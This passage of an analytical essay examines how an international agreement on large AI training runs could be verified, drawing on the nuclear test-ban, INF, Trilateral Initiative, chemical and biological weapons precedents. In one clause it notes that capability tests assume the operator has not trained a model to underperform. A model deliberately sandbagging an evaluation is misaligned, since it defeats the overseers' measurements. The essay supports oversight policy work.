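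This also explains why Foster worried more about a series of tests than a single one. Suppose intelligence left 25 suspicious events unexplained in a year, and six of them were nuclear tests. Seven random inspections would have had a 90% chance of reaching at least one test, and three would have had a 58% chance. If only one of the 25 events had been a test, the chances would have been 28% and 12%. Foster could accept six inspections because he thought one test would do the Soviet Union little good, but an official who feared a single test would have found even seven far too few.

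The formula holds only if an inspector who visits a violator always detects the breach. But an on-site inspection is "just a snapshot" of one place at one time (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). An operator could finish a forbidden run on Monday and show inspectors ordinary customer work on Tuesday. If each visit to a violator had only a 50% chance of detecting the breach, 37 inspections would succeed 64% of the time instead of 91%. Tamper-evident records would help by letting the inspector check what happened before the visit.

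The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which sites the inspectors will choose. Inspectors may do better than the formula if they have good intelligence and go to the most suspicious sites first. But sampling declared sites can't reveal undeclared ones. If a state runs its forbidden project in a hidden building, inspectors could visit all 100 declared data centres and find nothing. Early nuclear safeguards had the same weakness, although Baker found that every weapons programme they missed was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb.

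Repeating the inspections helps, but it takes time. Over three years, ten random visits a year would have an 80% chance of finding at least one of the five violators, if the five kept cheating. That might deter a cautious government, but it would fail Nitze's test because the violators could have trained and copied their models long before the third year.

### What to count in AI

Before inspectors can use the formula, the parties have to decide what to count. Chips are the easiest choice because inspectors can count them and few factories make them. An agreement could limit chips as the SALT agreements limited launchers. But a limit on chips alone would restrict a country's capabilities without revealing how it was using them.

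The sampling example counts data centres because they are larger and easier to find. But they make a poor legal unit, since developers can spread one run across several buildings.

Counting training runs serves the purpose of Daley's agreement better, because each side wants notice of a large run wherever it takes place. However, a run has no natural boundary, since a developer may pause it, change the data, resume it at another site, then train the result further for a particular task. Counting each stage separately lets nearly every project stay below the threshold, while counting all the stages together requires somebody to trace a model's history through months of records.

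The parties care most about capability, meaning what the finished model can do. Baker's example is a rule that training must stop once a model's cyberattack ability reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. Such a rule wouldn't need to change when training became cheaper. But inspectors would need access to the model, confidence that the operator hadn't taught it to underperform, and a test that both governments accepted. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could check. They argue that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens.

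One way to combine these units is to follow the IAEA, whose inspectors consider both how much material a state would need for a bomb and how long it would need to use it. For AI, a "significant quantity" of chips could be the number that would complete a forbidden run before the other side could respond. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, about 12,900 chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If the response took a year, about 3,200 chips would be enough, because they would have more time to finish the run. The parties could then require inspectors to detect when that many chips were missing from the accounts, at one site or across several.

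The comparison becomes less accurate over time because the computation needed for a model of a given ability has been falling fast. The amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't shrink each year, so the IAEA could use the same 8 kg figure in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries.

### How a threshold loses its meaning

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a realistic example because California used that figure in its 2025 law on frontier AI. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could reach the same result with 10^26 / 3^t FLOP after t years. The last column shows how many chips could finish that run in 90 days.

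| Years after signing | FLOP for the same result | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 12,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 480 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 53 |

After two years, a developer could use a ninth of the computation to produce the model that the parties once wanted to know about. The agreement would allow the run and not require anyone to declare it, so the parties would lose their warning. The run would also fit in a building much harder to pick out from space.

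The threefold rate is an estimate of past progress. At a twofold rate, the same result would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and at a fivefold rate it would need 4 × 10^24. Any of these rates would greatly change the compute needed over the life of a treaty, and negotiators can't know which to plan for.

A similar problem appeared during the test-ban talks. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only if their seismic magnitude was at least 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that figure. American experts used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is magnitude and Y is the explosive power in kilotons, which put the limit at about 19 kilotons. Later measurements, which Richards and Zavales summarize, put the limit at about 10 kilotons for a typical test in Nevada. At the main Soviet site, where the ground carried the signal differently, it was only 2.5 kilotons,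 so the same magnitude would have held Soviet tests to a quarter of the size of American ones.

A shared FLOP limit could be uneven in the same way. If one country's training methods were three times as efficient as the other's, it would need only 10^26 FLOP to match a model the other trained with 3 × 10^26. The country with the advantage would not want to reveal it during the negotiations, and the other might discover it only after signing.

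Baker proposes updating the threshold so that it continues to cover high-risk training as efficiency improves. The simplest method would be to cut it automatically, perhaps by a factor of three each year, unless both parties agreed otherwise. But a lower threshold would also cover more ordinary commercial work. After five years of such cuts, it would include training runs that 53 chips could complete in three months.

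Whether the threshold should fall at all depends on what the parties fear. If they fear a particular ability, such as designing a serious cyberattack, they need to lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to achieve. If they fear that the rival will move ahead of everyone else, they need to watch the largest training runs. Those runs have been getting larger, so a fixed threshold would become too low, and inspectors would receive more and more notices about models that had become ordinary.

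### How much checking past treaties demanded

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how demanding past agreements were by scoring 31 of them from 0 to 100, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. The score combines six features: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections happen automatically, the provisions on national technical means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The first two carry the most weight.

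START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82. The Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other, scored 36.47. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82, and a treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed scored 13.82.

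Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Biological weapons can be catastrophic, for example, yet governments accepted almost no checks on them. Wan and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by politics. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand rigorous inspection because they had similar weapons and similar reasons to worry, whereas agreements among many countries tended to have weaker verification. The Iran deal fits this explanation less well, because Iran accepted inspections that the other parties did not, in return for sanctions relief. This suggests that a country can agree to intrusive, one-sided inspections if it gets something else it wants. That may be relevant to China, which wants access to more advanced chips.

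The scores are only a rough guide. The team produced them during a two-day research event in April 2026 and chose the weights itself, though its online tool lets users try others. The method is far too imprecise to justify two decimal places. The ranking is also based on what treaties provide for, so it is little help in judging whether inspectors would detect cheating. The Antarctic Treaty scored only 17.35, although it lets observers go anywhere on the continent.

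For AI, Wan and colleagues think governments could most easily accept reporting requirements and checks that follow automatically from an agreed trigger. They expect deep access to systems and training data to be much harder to obtain. Daley's arrangement is of the easier kind until its secretariat finds something suspicious. It would then need managed access to a foreign data centre, the sort of provision that put START I at the top of the list. In the sampling calculation, a site that inspectors never examine adds nothing to the chance of detection. Negotiators might therefore make violations harder to detect if they gave in to the temptation to settle for the declarations and leave access for later.

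### What would settle the standard for AI

Researchers could supply some of the missing figures. In a blind trial, one team would hide forbidden runs among ordinary work on a real cluster while another tried to find them with the proposed instruments. Repeated trials would show how many false alarms inspectors would have to investigate and how often a visit or a sensor misses a breach, a rate the sampling formula currently sets at zero. Regular measurements of training efficiency could show how quickly the parties' threshold was becoming outdated.

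Governments would still have to specify what their response would be and how long it would take. Better training methods shorten the time available, just as faster clusters do. At the threefold rate, in two years the 12,900 chips that need 90 days for a forbidden run today could produce an equivalent model in ten days. The other side would then need to respond much faster or have some warning before the run began, such as a report that somebody was assembling the chips.

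They would also have to judge how much one successful violation matters, and the nuclear standard may be too lenient for AI. Foster could accept missing a single test because a new weapon needed several. American designers at Livermore expected to need six or eight tests to turn their fusion device into even a limited weapon, and each test would give inspectors another chance to detect the violation. An AI developer may need only one successful large training run, after which it can copy the model as often as it likes.

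If one hidden run could give a country a decisive lead, ten random visits among 100 data centres would be far too few. The parties would need to monitor every large site continuously and search hard for undeclared ones. If the run gave only a few months' advantage, which the other side could make up once it knew, a much lower chance of detection would meet Nitze's test.

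## Whether compliance can be shown without giving away secrets

If rival governments monitored each other's data centres continuously, each would worry about what else the other's instruments might reveal.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this worry as the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons. Inspectors who look for cheating may also notice the layout of a base or a gap in its defences, which would help their government in a war or an arms race. They therefore need enough access to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that it endangers the host (the security requirement). If no level of access meets both requirements, the two states can't make a deal, even if a deal would leave both better off.

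### A deal that works and one that doesn't

Coe and Vaynman's model follows two states over many rounds of bargaining, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows the idea. The host gains 60 if it cheats and escapes detection, and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. If p is the chance that they catch it, the host complies when:

40p ≥ 60(1 − p)

This is true when p is at least 60%. The inspecting state gains 30 from the agreement. It will break the agreement if it can gain more than that by using its inspectors' knowledge to attack the host or out-arm it. Suppose this knowledge is worth 40p at a site with few other secrets and 60p at a site with many.

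| Chance of detection | Does the host comply? | Value of what inspectors learn, few secrets | Value of what inspectors learn, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 16 | 24 |
| 50% | No | 20 | 30 |
| 60% | Yes | 24 | 36 |
| 75% | Yes | 30 | 45 |
| 90% | Yes | 36 | 54 |

At the site with few secrets, the two states can agree on any level of access that gives a detection chance between 60% and 75%. At the site with many secrets, access is safe only up to a detection chance of 50%, and at that level the host would cheat.

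In the model, the states could always reach a deal if inspections exposed nothing useful, however tempting it was to cheat. If undetected cheating were worth 960 instead of 60, inspectors would need a 96% chance of catching it, but the host would have no reason to refuse the extra access. A government that places a very high value on a lead in AI could therefore still sign an agreement if inspectors could be almost certain of finding a violation without learning much else. Hidden data centres make that certainty hard to reach.

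Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it still had weapons.

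A host may also want to hide a weakness. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its military stocks had run so low. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it. China could have a similar reason to stop inspectors from counting its advanced chips if the count would show how far behind it was.

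The INF Treaty became possible when both sides decided that inspections were less dangerous than they had thought. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it couldn't safely give Soviet inspectors the same access. It later settled for permanent monitoring at one factory, in Votkinsk, with the X-ray machine. Soviet leaders meanwhile concluded that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

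### Technologies with both civil and military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies, nearly all of which also have civil uses, to find out why states have managed to control some and not others. They argue that it depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civil one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

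| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements came most easily | Warships: states relied on their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, space weapons since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspectors need to see a lot, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. They also saw that inspections would let the Soviets confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

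Space technology became harder to control as it developed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit without any inspections, because early military satellites were easy to recognize. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle wasn't a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" to American secrets.

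It isn't always clear which factor made an agreement possible. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limit them in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like rockets for launching spacecraft.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the "dead zone" alongside cyber weapons and drones. Inspectors could recognize a military AI system only by examining its inner workings, and governments would refuse to allow this because many other systems use similar methods. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but a violation would then become visible only after it had done damage.

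This forecast goes beyond their data. They left out technologies that only support or form part of a weapon, such as microprocessors, and much of AI is like that. They also had limits on military AI in mind, whereas Daley's arrangement covers every large training run, so inspectors wouldn't have to tell a military model from a civil one. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, states could similarly have banned all motor vehicles to stop each other from building tanks. Such a ban would have been easy to check but might have harmed the civilian economy too much, whereas giving notice of a training run is a far smaller burden.

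Even with notice, an inspection could expose secrets. One data centre may hold a bank's records, a company's unreleased model and military work, and an inspector looking for an undeclared run could come across any of them.

### How an information barrier works

An information barrier takes a measurement for inspectors and shows them only the answer. Nuclear scientists developed the idea because the radiation from a warhead can reveal details of its design. Nuclear-weapon states also have a legal reason to hide those details, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

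The Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together from 1996 to 2002, designed a system for plutonium that worked like this:

1. The host puts a sealed container into a closed chamber. Inspectors can check the container's tag and seal but never see the contents.
2. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container, and a computer checks whether they match plutonium.
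3. The computer works out whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, meaning that it has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240.
4. A neutron detector and the gamma-ray readings together give the mass, which the computer compares with a minimum agreed for that site.
5. The inspectors see a green light for yes or a red light for no. The readings stay inside, and the system shuts down if anyone opens it.

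Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms. Containers with 2.1 and 4 kilograms of plutonium both produce a green light, so the inspectors don't learn how much the weapon uses. But they could find out if they were free to change the minimum. Each measurement could halve the range of possible masses, so ten could narrow a mass between zero and 10 kilograms to within about 10 grams. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand on what the inspectors may test.

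They also have to trust the machine. The host may suspect that it secretly stores or transmits the readings, while the inspectors may suspect that it shows green whatever is inside. A check that reassures the host can alarm the inspectors. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes what would happen if the IAEA supplied the equipment. American or Russian experts would examine it using methods they wouldn't disclose, and the agency would then have to make sure they hadn't altered it. If the experts rejected the equipment, they might refuse to explain why, or even to give it back.

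### What the Trilateral Initiative left unsettled

The Trilateral Initiative aimed to put surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. The United States had already placed 12 tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium under voluntary safeguards in 1993, but could have taken the material back at any time.

Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the three parties first looked for an instrument that could measure freely without picking up anything secret. They found none, so they chose the information barrier. They also decided not to establish whether the plutonium had come from a warhead, because that would have raised greater security concerns and required trustworthy reference measurements of real warheads. A green light would therefore confirm that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but it wouldn't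 prove that anyone had dismantled a weapon.

To decide how many containers to check, the parties assumed that a state could change the strategic balance by taking back about 1% of the monitored material, though they never formally adopted this figure. They also negotiated a model legal agreement between 1999 and 2001, according to Rockwood, a lawyer who has written about its legal framework.

Three problems remained when the project ended. The parties had no official estimate of the cost, though an unofficial one put it at $10 million a year. They couldn't agree on when material could no longer be reused in weapons. And they hadn't finished designing, building and testing the equipment together, which they wanted to do so that each could trust it. The joint working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out verification. Mayhew is more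 cautious about the equipment but thinks the parties could probably have settled all three problems with more time. But new administrations in Washington and Moscow decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea later put it.

Russian and American weapons laboratories kept working on the prototype and tested it as late as 2010. Mayhew reports that the demonstrations satisfied Russian security officials, which suggests that a security service can accept a measuring device developed with a rival. But the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the device for itself.

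### What Britain and Norway tried

Britain and Norway began developing a simpler information barrier in 2007, to see whether a country without nuclear weapons could help check the dismantling of a warhead. They agreed on a design, and each built one prototype. Hoibraten (2011) describes a portable, battery-powered device made from cheap commercial parts, which reduced the number of components either side had to trust.

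In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and British inspectors from the fictional Luvania monitored the dismantling of a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The countries swapped roles the following year, when the British hosted a preparatory visit. The exercise went far better than its planners had expected, according to the UK government's *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification*, but it was intrusive and strained the facility's security staff. It also left open how inspectors could be sure the object they were shown at the start was a real warhead.

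Later work concentrated on the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. In *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015), the two governments said they were still considering how to interpret the device's results in practice. A red light is particularly hard to interpret because nobody is allowed to see the readings behind it. It could mean that the host swapped the object or that the detector is faulty. If the device wrongly showed red 1% of the time, testing 500 containers that all held what the host declared would produce about five red lights.

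Britain and Norway are also allies, and the exercise used no real nuclear secrets, so it was a better test of procedures than of whether rivals would trust the equipment.

### Information barriers for AI

The proposed tools for AI would also hide the evidence and reveal only an agreed result.

| Tool | What the verifier learns | What the two sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Whether data produced later match the record made during the work | The hardware that made the record |
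| Sealed monitoring device | Whether power use or network traffic fits the declared work | That the device can't spy and nobody can fool it |
| Jointly trusted data centre | Whether the operator's code and data pass an agreed test | The building, guards, chips and test software |

Harack argues that such tools could let the United States and China check each other without giving up their secrets. The tools depend on privacy-preserving computation, a family of techniques for running a program on data without revealing the data. Both sides can read the program in full and confirm that it will release only the agreed answer, whereas a human inspector may remember everything in the room.

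In the numerical example, this might reduce the value of what inspectors learn at the site with many secrets from 60p to 20p. Even if inspectors were certain to catch a violation, they would learn secrets worth only 20, so the agreement would be safe for the host.

Showing compliance without giving away secrets is also easier in one way for AI than for nuclear weapons. A developer can take copies of its code and data to a neutral building for testing, while a government is unlikely to do the same with a warhead.

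Each side would still have to decide whether to trust the chips' manufacturer. An Nvidia chip using confidential computing, for example, proves what code it is running by signing a statement with a secret key that Nvidia built into it. Chinese officials who relied on the signature would be trusting an American company, and they might suspect that American intelligence had the key. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

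The parties could instead use simple devices made with older technology and destroy some of them to look inside. Suppose a state supplies 200 devices and has tampered with five. If the other side takes apart 50 at random, it has a 77% chance of finding at least one of the five. This works only if the experts can recognize the tampering, and it wouldn't reveal an unnoticed mistake in the shared design.

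Both governments would also need to certify the software. For nuclear inspections, the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* requires both host and inspector to confirm that equipment can't collect sensitive information and performs only agreed tasks. The trilateral device could use the same three questions indefinitely, because plutonium doesn't change. But tests of AI models would need frequent updates, and both governments would have to certify each update.

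Secret tests make this harder. Harack wants the verifier to be able to hide some of its tests, partly because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons could itself contain dangerous knowledge. But then the host can't read all the code that runs on its data. It would have to rely on a part of the system that both sides could read and that let out only a yes or no from each test. The parties would also need to limit the number of tests, because enough answers could together reveal a secret, just as inspectors could work out the mass of plutonium by repeatedly changing the minimum they test for.

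It is harder to say whether the security services would accept any of this. The Russian officials approved a fairly simple device that needed no internet connection. Mayhew thinks that even a modern version would have to stay offline, and that a cyberattack could cast doubt on everything it had checked. A data centre is far more complicated, and two of the world's most capable intelligence services would have strong reasons to break into this one.

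### When better analysis makes a deal harder

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Better analysis of the evidence makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets the verifier infer more about everything else. If the host responds by handing over less evidence, the verifier is less certain, and opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access.

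Suppose a data centre hands over its power records every month. These records give the verifier a 50% chance of detecting a violation and reveal 20 units of other secret information. Somewhat fuller records would raise the chance to the required 60% and reveal 24 units, so a deal is possible.

Now suppose better software extracts more from the original records. The chance of detection rises to 65%, but analysts can also work out when the host is developing a new model. The value of what they learn rises to 35, which is more than the host can safely allow. Even if the host hands over fewer records, so that the chance of detection falls to 60%, the records reveal about 32, which is still too much, so a deal that was possible with the old software no longer is.

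Better analysis does harm only when it helps spying considerably more than it helps detection. If the value of what analysts learn had risen only to 26, the host could have provided fewer records and still reassured the other side.

Domestic politics could rule out the deal even if no new software appeared. If opponents persuaded their government to insist on an 80% chance of detection, the original method would reveal secrets worth 32, which is again too much.

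Harack's approach could avoid this problem by running the analysis inside a sealed device. American analysts could then keep improving the detection software without seeing any more of a Chinese data centre's records, though the two governments would still have to certify each new version.

This protects only the information that stays inside the device. The verifier would still know where the declared data centres were and roughly how many chips they held, and could use better software to learn more from satellite images and interviews with staff. Cryptographic proof also can't show that an operator declared all its work. Similarly, a seal on a plutonium container can show that nobody has opened it, but not whether there is another container elsewhere. Inspectors would still need to visit suspicious buildings, where they might see something secret. Privacy-preserving computation could therefore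 remove much of the conflict at declared sites, but Daley's argument would still apply to the search for undeclared ones.

### A test by hostile experts

The participants in the OpenMined demonstration all wanted it to work. A more convincing test would involve people who wanted it to fail.

The two governments could build a small neutral facility and put a commercial model and some invented secrets in it, much as Britain and Norway used cobalt instead of plutonium. Specialists from both countries' intelligence services would then attack it. Some would try to get a forbidden training run approved, while others would try to steal the secrets. Both sides would receive spare devices to take apart, and they would agree beforehand on what counted as a successful attack.

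A team that found a weakness might keep it secret for later use. But the same equipment would eventually be installed in both countries' data centres, so a government that concealed a flaw would risk exposing its own secrets. That gives each side some reason to report what it finds, though an intelligence service confident that nobody else knew about the flaw might still conceal it.

If neither side broke the system during a long trial, and both security services then allowed it into a working data centre, Harack's case for declared sites would be much stronger. If the attackers succeeded, engineers would know what to fix. If they failed but a security service still refused to install the equipment, better engineering alone would probably not change its mind.

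## Whether technical work done before negotiations brings agreement nearer

Governments can test monitoring equipment together before treaty talks begin. Several times during and after the Cold War, officials sent scientists ahead of negotiators, or alongside them, to find out what inspectors could detect. Five of these efforts are well enough known to compare, and their political results differ widely.

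### The Geneva experts of 1958

On 1 July 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. The United States, Britain, France and Canada formed one team. The Soviet Union came with Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville, who took part, wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, that the Soviets had apparently written the papers those three countries' delegates presented.

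The Western side insisted on a purely technical agenda. The Soviets spent two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded, asked for a day's delay, and then gave way. After that the scientists mostly discussed science, though with politics in mind. The Soviets tended to make detection look easy and argued from theory, while the Americans stressed the difficulties and argued from measurements.

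The first real test of the method was a dispute over how far away sound waves from explosions could be detected. The Soviets proposed ranges calculated from theory. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real explosions and found that the ranges would be much shorter. After some debate, the Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes.

The Soviets found it harder to concede on aircraft. The West wanted planes to collect radioactive debris, but the Soviets feared spying and held out for several weeks. They finally agreed that a country's own planes could make such flights over its territory with foreign observers on board. Scoville concluded that the Soviets would give way to a sound technical position because they wanted an agreement. In *Telegram Denuc 103 From Geneva*, Villard passed on a similar judgement to Washington, that the instructions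 of the Soviet chairman, Fedorov, had changed during the meeting. The scientists were therefore doing some of the bargaining that diplomats would otherwise have done.

They also bargained over the size of the network. To police explosions as small as one kiloton, the West wanted about 650 monitoring stations and the Soviets wanted 100. The West then suggested designing for five kilotons, for which it wanted between 160 and 170 stations and the Soviets wanted 130. The Soviets accepted the Western number. Each station would need about 30 specialists, so the network would have employed about 5,000. The experts expected it to identify at least 90% of seismic events of five kilotons or more, which might still leave as many as 100 events a year for inspectors to investigate.

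American leaders were willing to accept a technically imperfect verification system. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the Secretary of State's view that such a system could be good enough if it made cheating too risky for the Soviet Union.

The conference ended in August with detailed specifications for the equipment, but the experts had not settled who would run the network. Fedorov had asked them to recognise the need for "parity" in its governing body and said that nobody could set up that body until the two sides had resolved the question. Villard reported in *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva* that Fisk, who led the Western team, refused to discuss it under any circumstances.

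### How new data unsettled the consensus

The seismic conclusions were based on little evidence, because the American data on underground explosions came from one test, Rainier, in September 1957. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, the experts relied on "first motion". An explosion first pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes it outwards in some directions and pulls it inwards in others. Stations on several sides of an event can therefore distinguish the two if each gets a clear reading of the first movement.

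In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, in a series called Hardtack II. The largest seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as scientists had expected from the Rainier test, and beyond 2,000 kilometres the first motion was harder to read. American seismologists concluded that what the experts had said about five-kiloton explosions was closer to true of explosions of about 20 kilotons. The network could still detect nearly as many explosions, but it would mistake far more earthquakes for possible explosions, so inspectors would have to make many more visits.

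The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows how senior officials handled this news at the end of December. They decided to show the data to the Soviet delegation the following Monday and to the public on Tuesday, and worried that a newspaper would publish it first. They expected the Soviets to suspect their motives, but one official argued that the Soviets would still prefer to face the problem before signing a treaty that committed them to many inspections.

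The president's science advisers thought engineers could repair the system. A station with 100 seismographs instead of ten, for example, might improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of three, because averaging reduces random noise by the square root of the number of instruments, and √10 is about 3.2. They also suggested filling the gaps with small unmanned stations every 100 to 150 kilometres.

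But these repairs would have put more foreign equipment on Soviet soil, a few months after the Soviets thought they had settled the matter. The Soviet delegation resisted reopening it, and a second meeting of experts in late 1959 ended in open disagreement. The diplomats were still arguing about inspections in 1963, when they dropped underground tests from the treaty.

AI researchers risk repeating the Rainier mistake. The most encouraging results on recognising training from a chip's power supply come from single Nvidia H200 chips. If negotiators wrote those detection rates into an agreement and a full cluster turned out to behave differently, the side that asked for more access would seem to be changing the terms.

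### Seismic trials before the test-ban treaty

The next group of seismologists had much longer to work. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, whose members came from governments on both sides of the Cold War. The group had the modest task of designing a worldwide exchange of seismic data and did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable.

The group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984, stations exchanged basic measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, for about two months. In 1991, they exchanged full digital recordings for six weeks. The third trial began in January 1995 and continued while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The trial network served as a prototype for the treaty's monitoring system.

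The group had worked for almost eighteen years before formal talks began in January 1994, and its trials did not start them. The talks began after the Cold War had ended and both Moscow and Washington had suspended testing. The trials surely helped diplomats finish the treaty in less than three years, because diplomats could choose among arrangements that seismologists had already operated. The seismologists had also found many of their mistakes in trials that committed nobody to anything, which the 1958 experts had no chance to do.

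### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they extended the limit to peaceful nuclear explosions. Both treaties took well over a decade to enter into force. Seismologists had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from a distance, and the ground at the two countries' test sites carried seismic waves differently. As a result, American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was breaking the limit.

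The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site, with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the explosive power. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The host also measured each explosion, so the two sides could compare results. They signed new verification protocols in June 1990, and both treaties entered into force that December.

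Panda and McKeon illustrate their article on AI verification with a photograph of the American and Soviet flags flying side by side on the tower at the Nevada site. The experiment there is the most attractive of the five precedents, but it was not really work done before negotiations. The two governments had signed the treaties years earlier, were already discussing how to verify them better, and had just signed the INF Treaty. The experiment helped two governments that wanted a result to agree on a procedure.

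Unofficial scientists had already worked near the Soviet test site. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers there. The group had no mandate from the US government, but it needed the Soviet government's permission.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to cover thousands of private factories. From the late 1980s, governments negotiating it in Geneva rehearsed the draft procedures at their own chemical plants and reported what went wrong. Inspectors practised checking production records, for example, while managers tried to protect their recipes. Britain also held practice inspections at military sites, and its experience helped shape the rules on managed access.

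The chemical industry took part and came to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Companies risked losing trade secrets, but they also had an interest in proving that they did not make weapons. Countries inspected themselves in these trials, so they didn't face hostile inspectors. The trials were therefore a better test of cost and inconvenience than of the chance of catching a cheat.

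Work on biological weapons took a different course. In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention could not agree to negotiate verification, so they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study its scientific and technical aspects. The experts examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993 and concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could be useful.

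Negotiators then spent more than six years on a protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the approach behind it, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger trade secrets and American defences against biological attack. American drug companies had opposed routine visits to their plants.

Verification was harder in biology, and efforts there also had worse luck. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and its operator can clean it before an inspector arrives. AI chips present much the same problem.

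### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Technical work | Participants | Technical result | Political outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Design of a worldwide detection network | Scientists from eight Eastern and Western states | Consensus, which new American data soon undermined | Partial test ban in 1963, without underground tests |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | Three worldwide trials of data exchange | Government seismologists, including American and Soviet ones | A working prototype | Comprehensive ban in 1996, still not in force |
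| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Measurement of one explosion at each side's test site | The United States and the Soviet Union | A procedure for on-site measurement | Treaties of 1974 and 1976 in force in 1990 |
| Chemical trial inspections, from the late 1980s | Rehearsals at each country's own plants | Negotiating governments and chemical companies | Workable rules for protecting secrets | Convention in force in 1997 |
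| VEREX and the protocol talks, 1992–2001 | Study of 21 measures, then negotiations | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention | Some combinations might help | American rejection in 2001 |

An official mandate and the participation of both rivals cannot explain the differences, because all five efforts had them. They may still be necessary.

Trials with real equipment may do more to bring agreement nearer. The seismologists, the bomb scientists and the chemical inspectors all tried out their methods where inspectors would use them, while the 1958 conference and VEREX worked mainly on paper. But the Trilateral Initiative also built and demonstrated equipment, and its sponsors still abandoned it. Governments are also more likely to let foreigners into a test site when they already want an agreement, so these visits may reflect that willingness more than they help produce an agreement.

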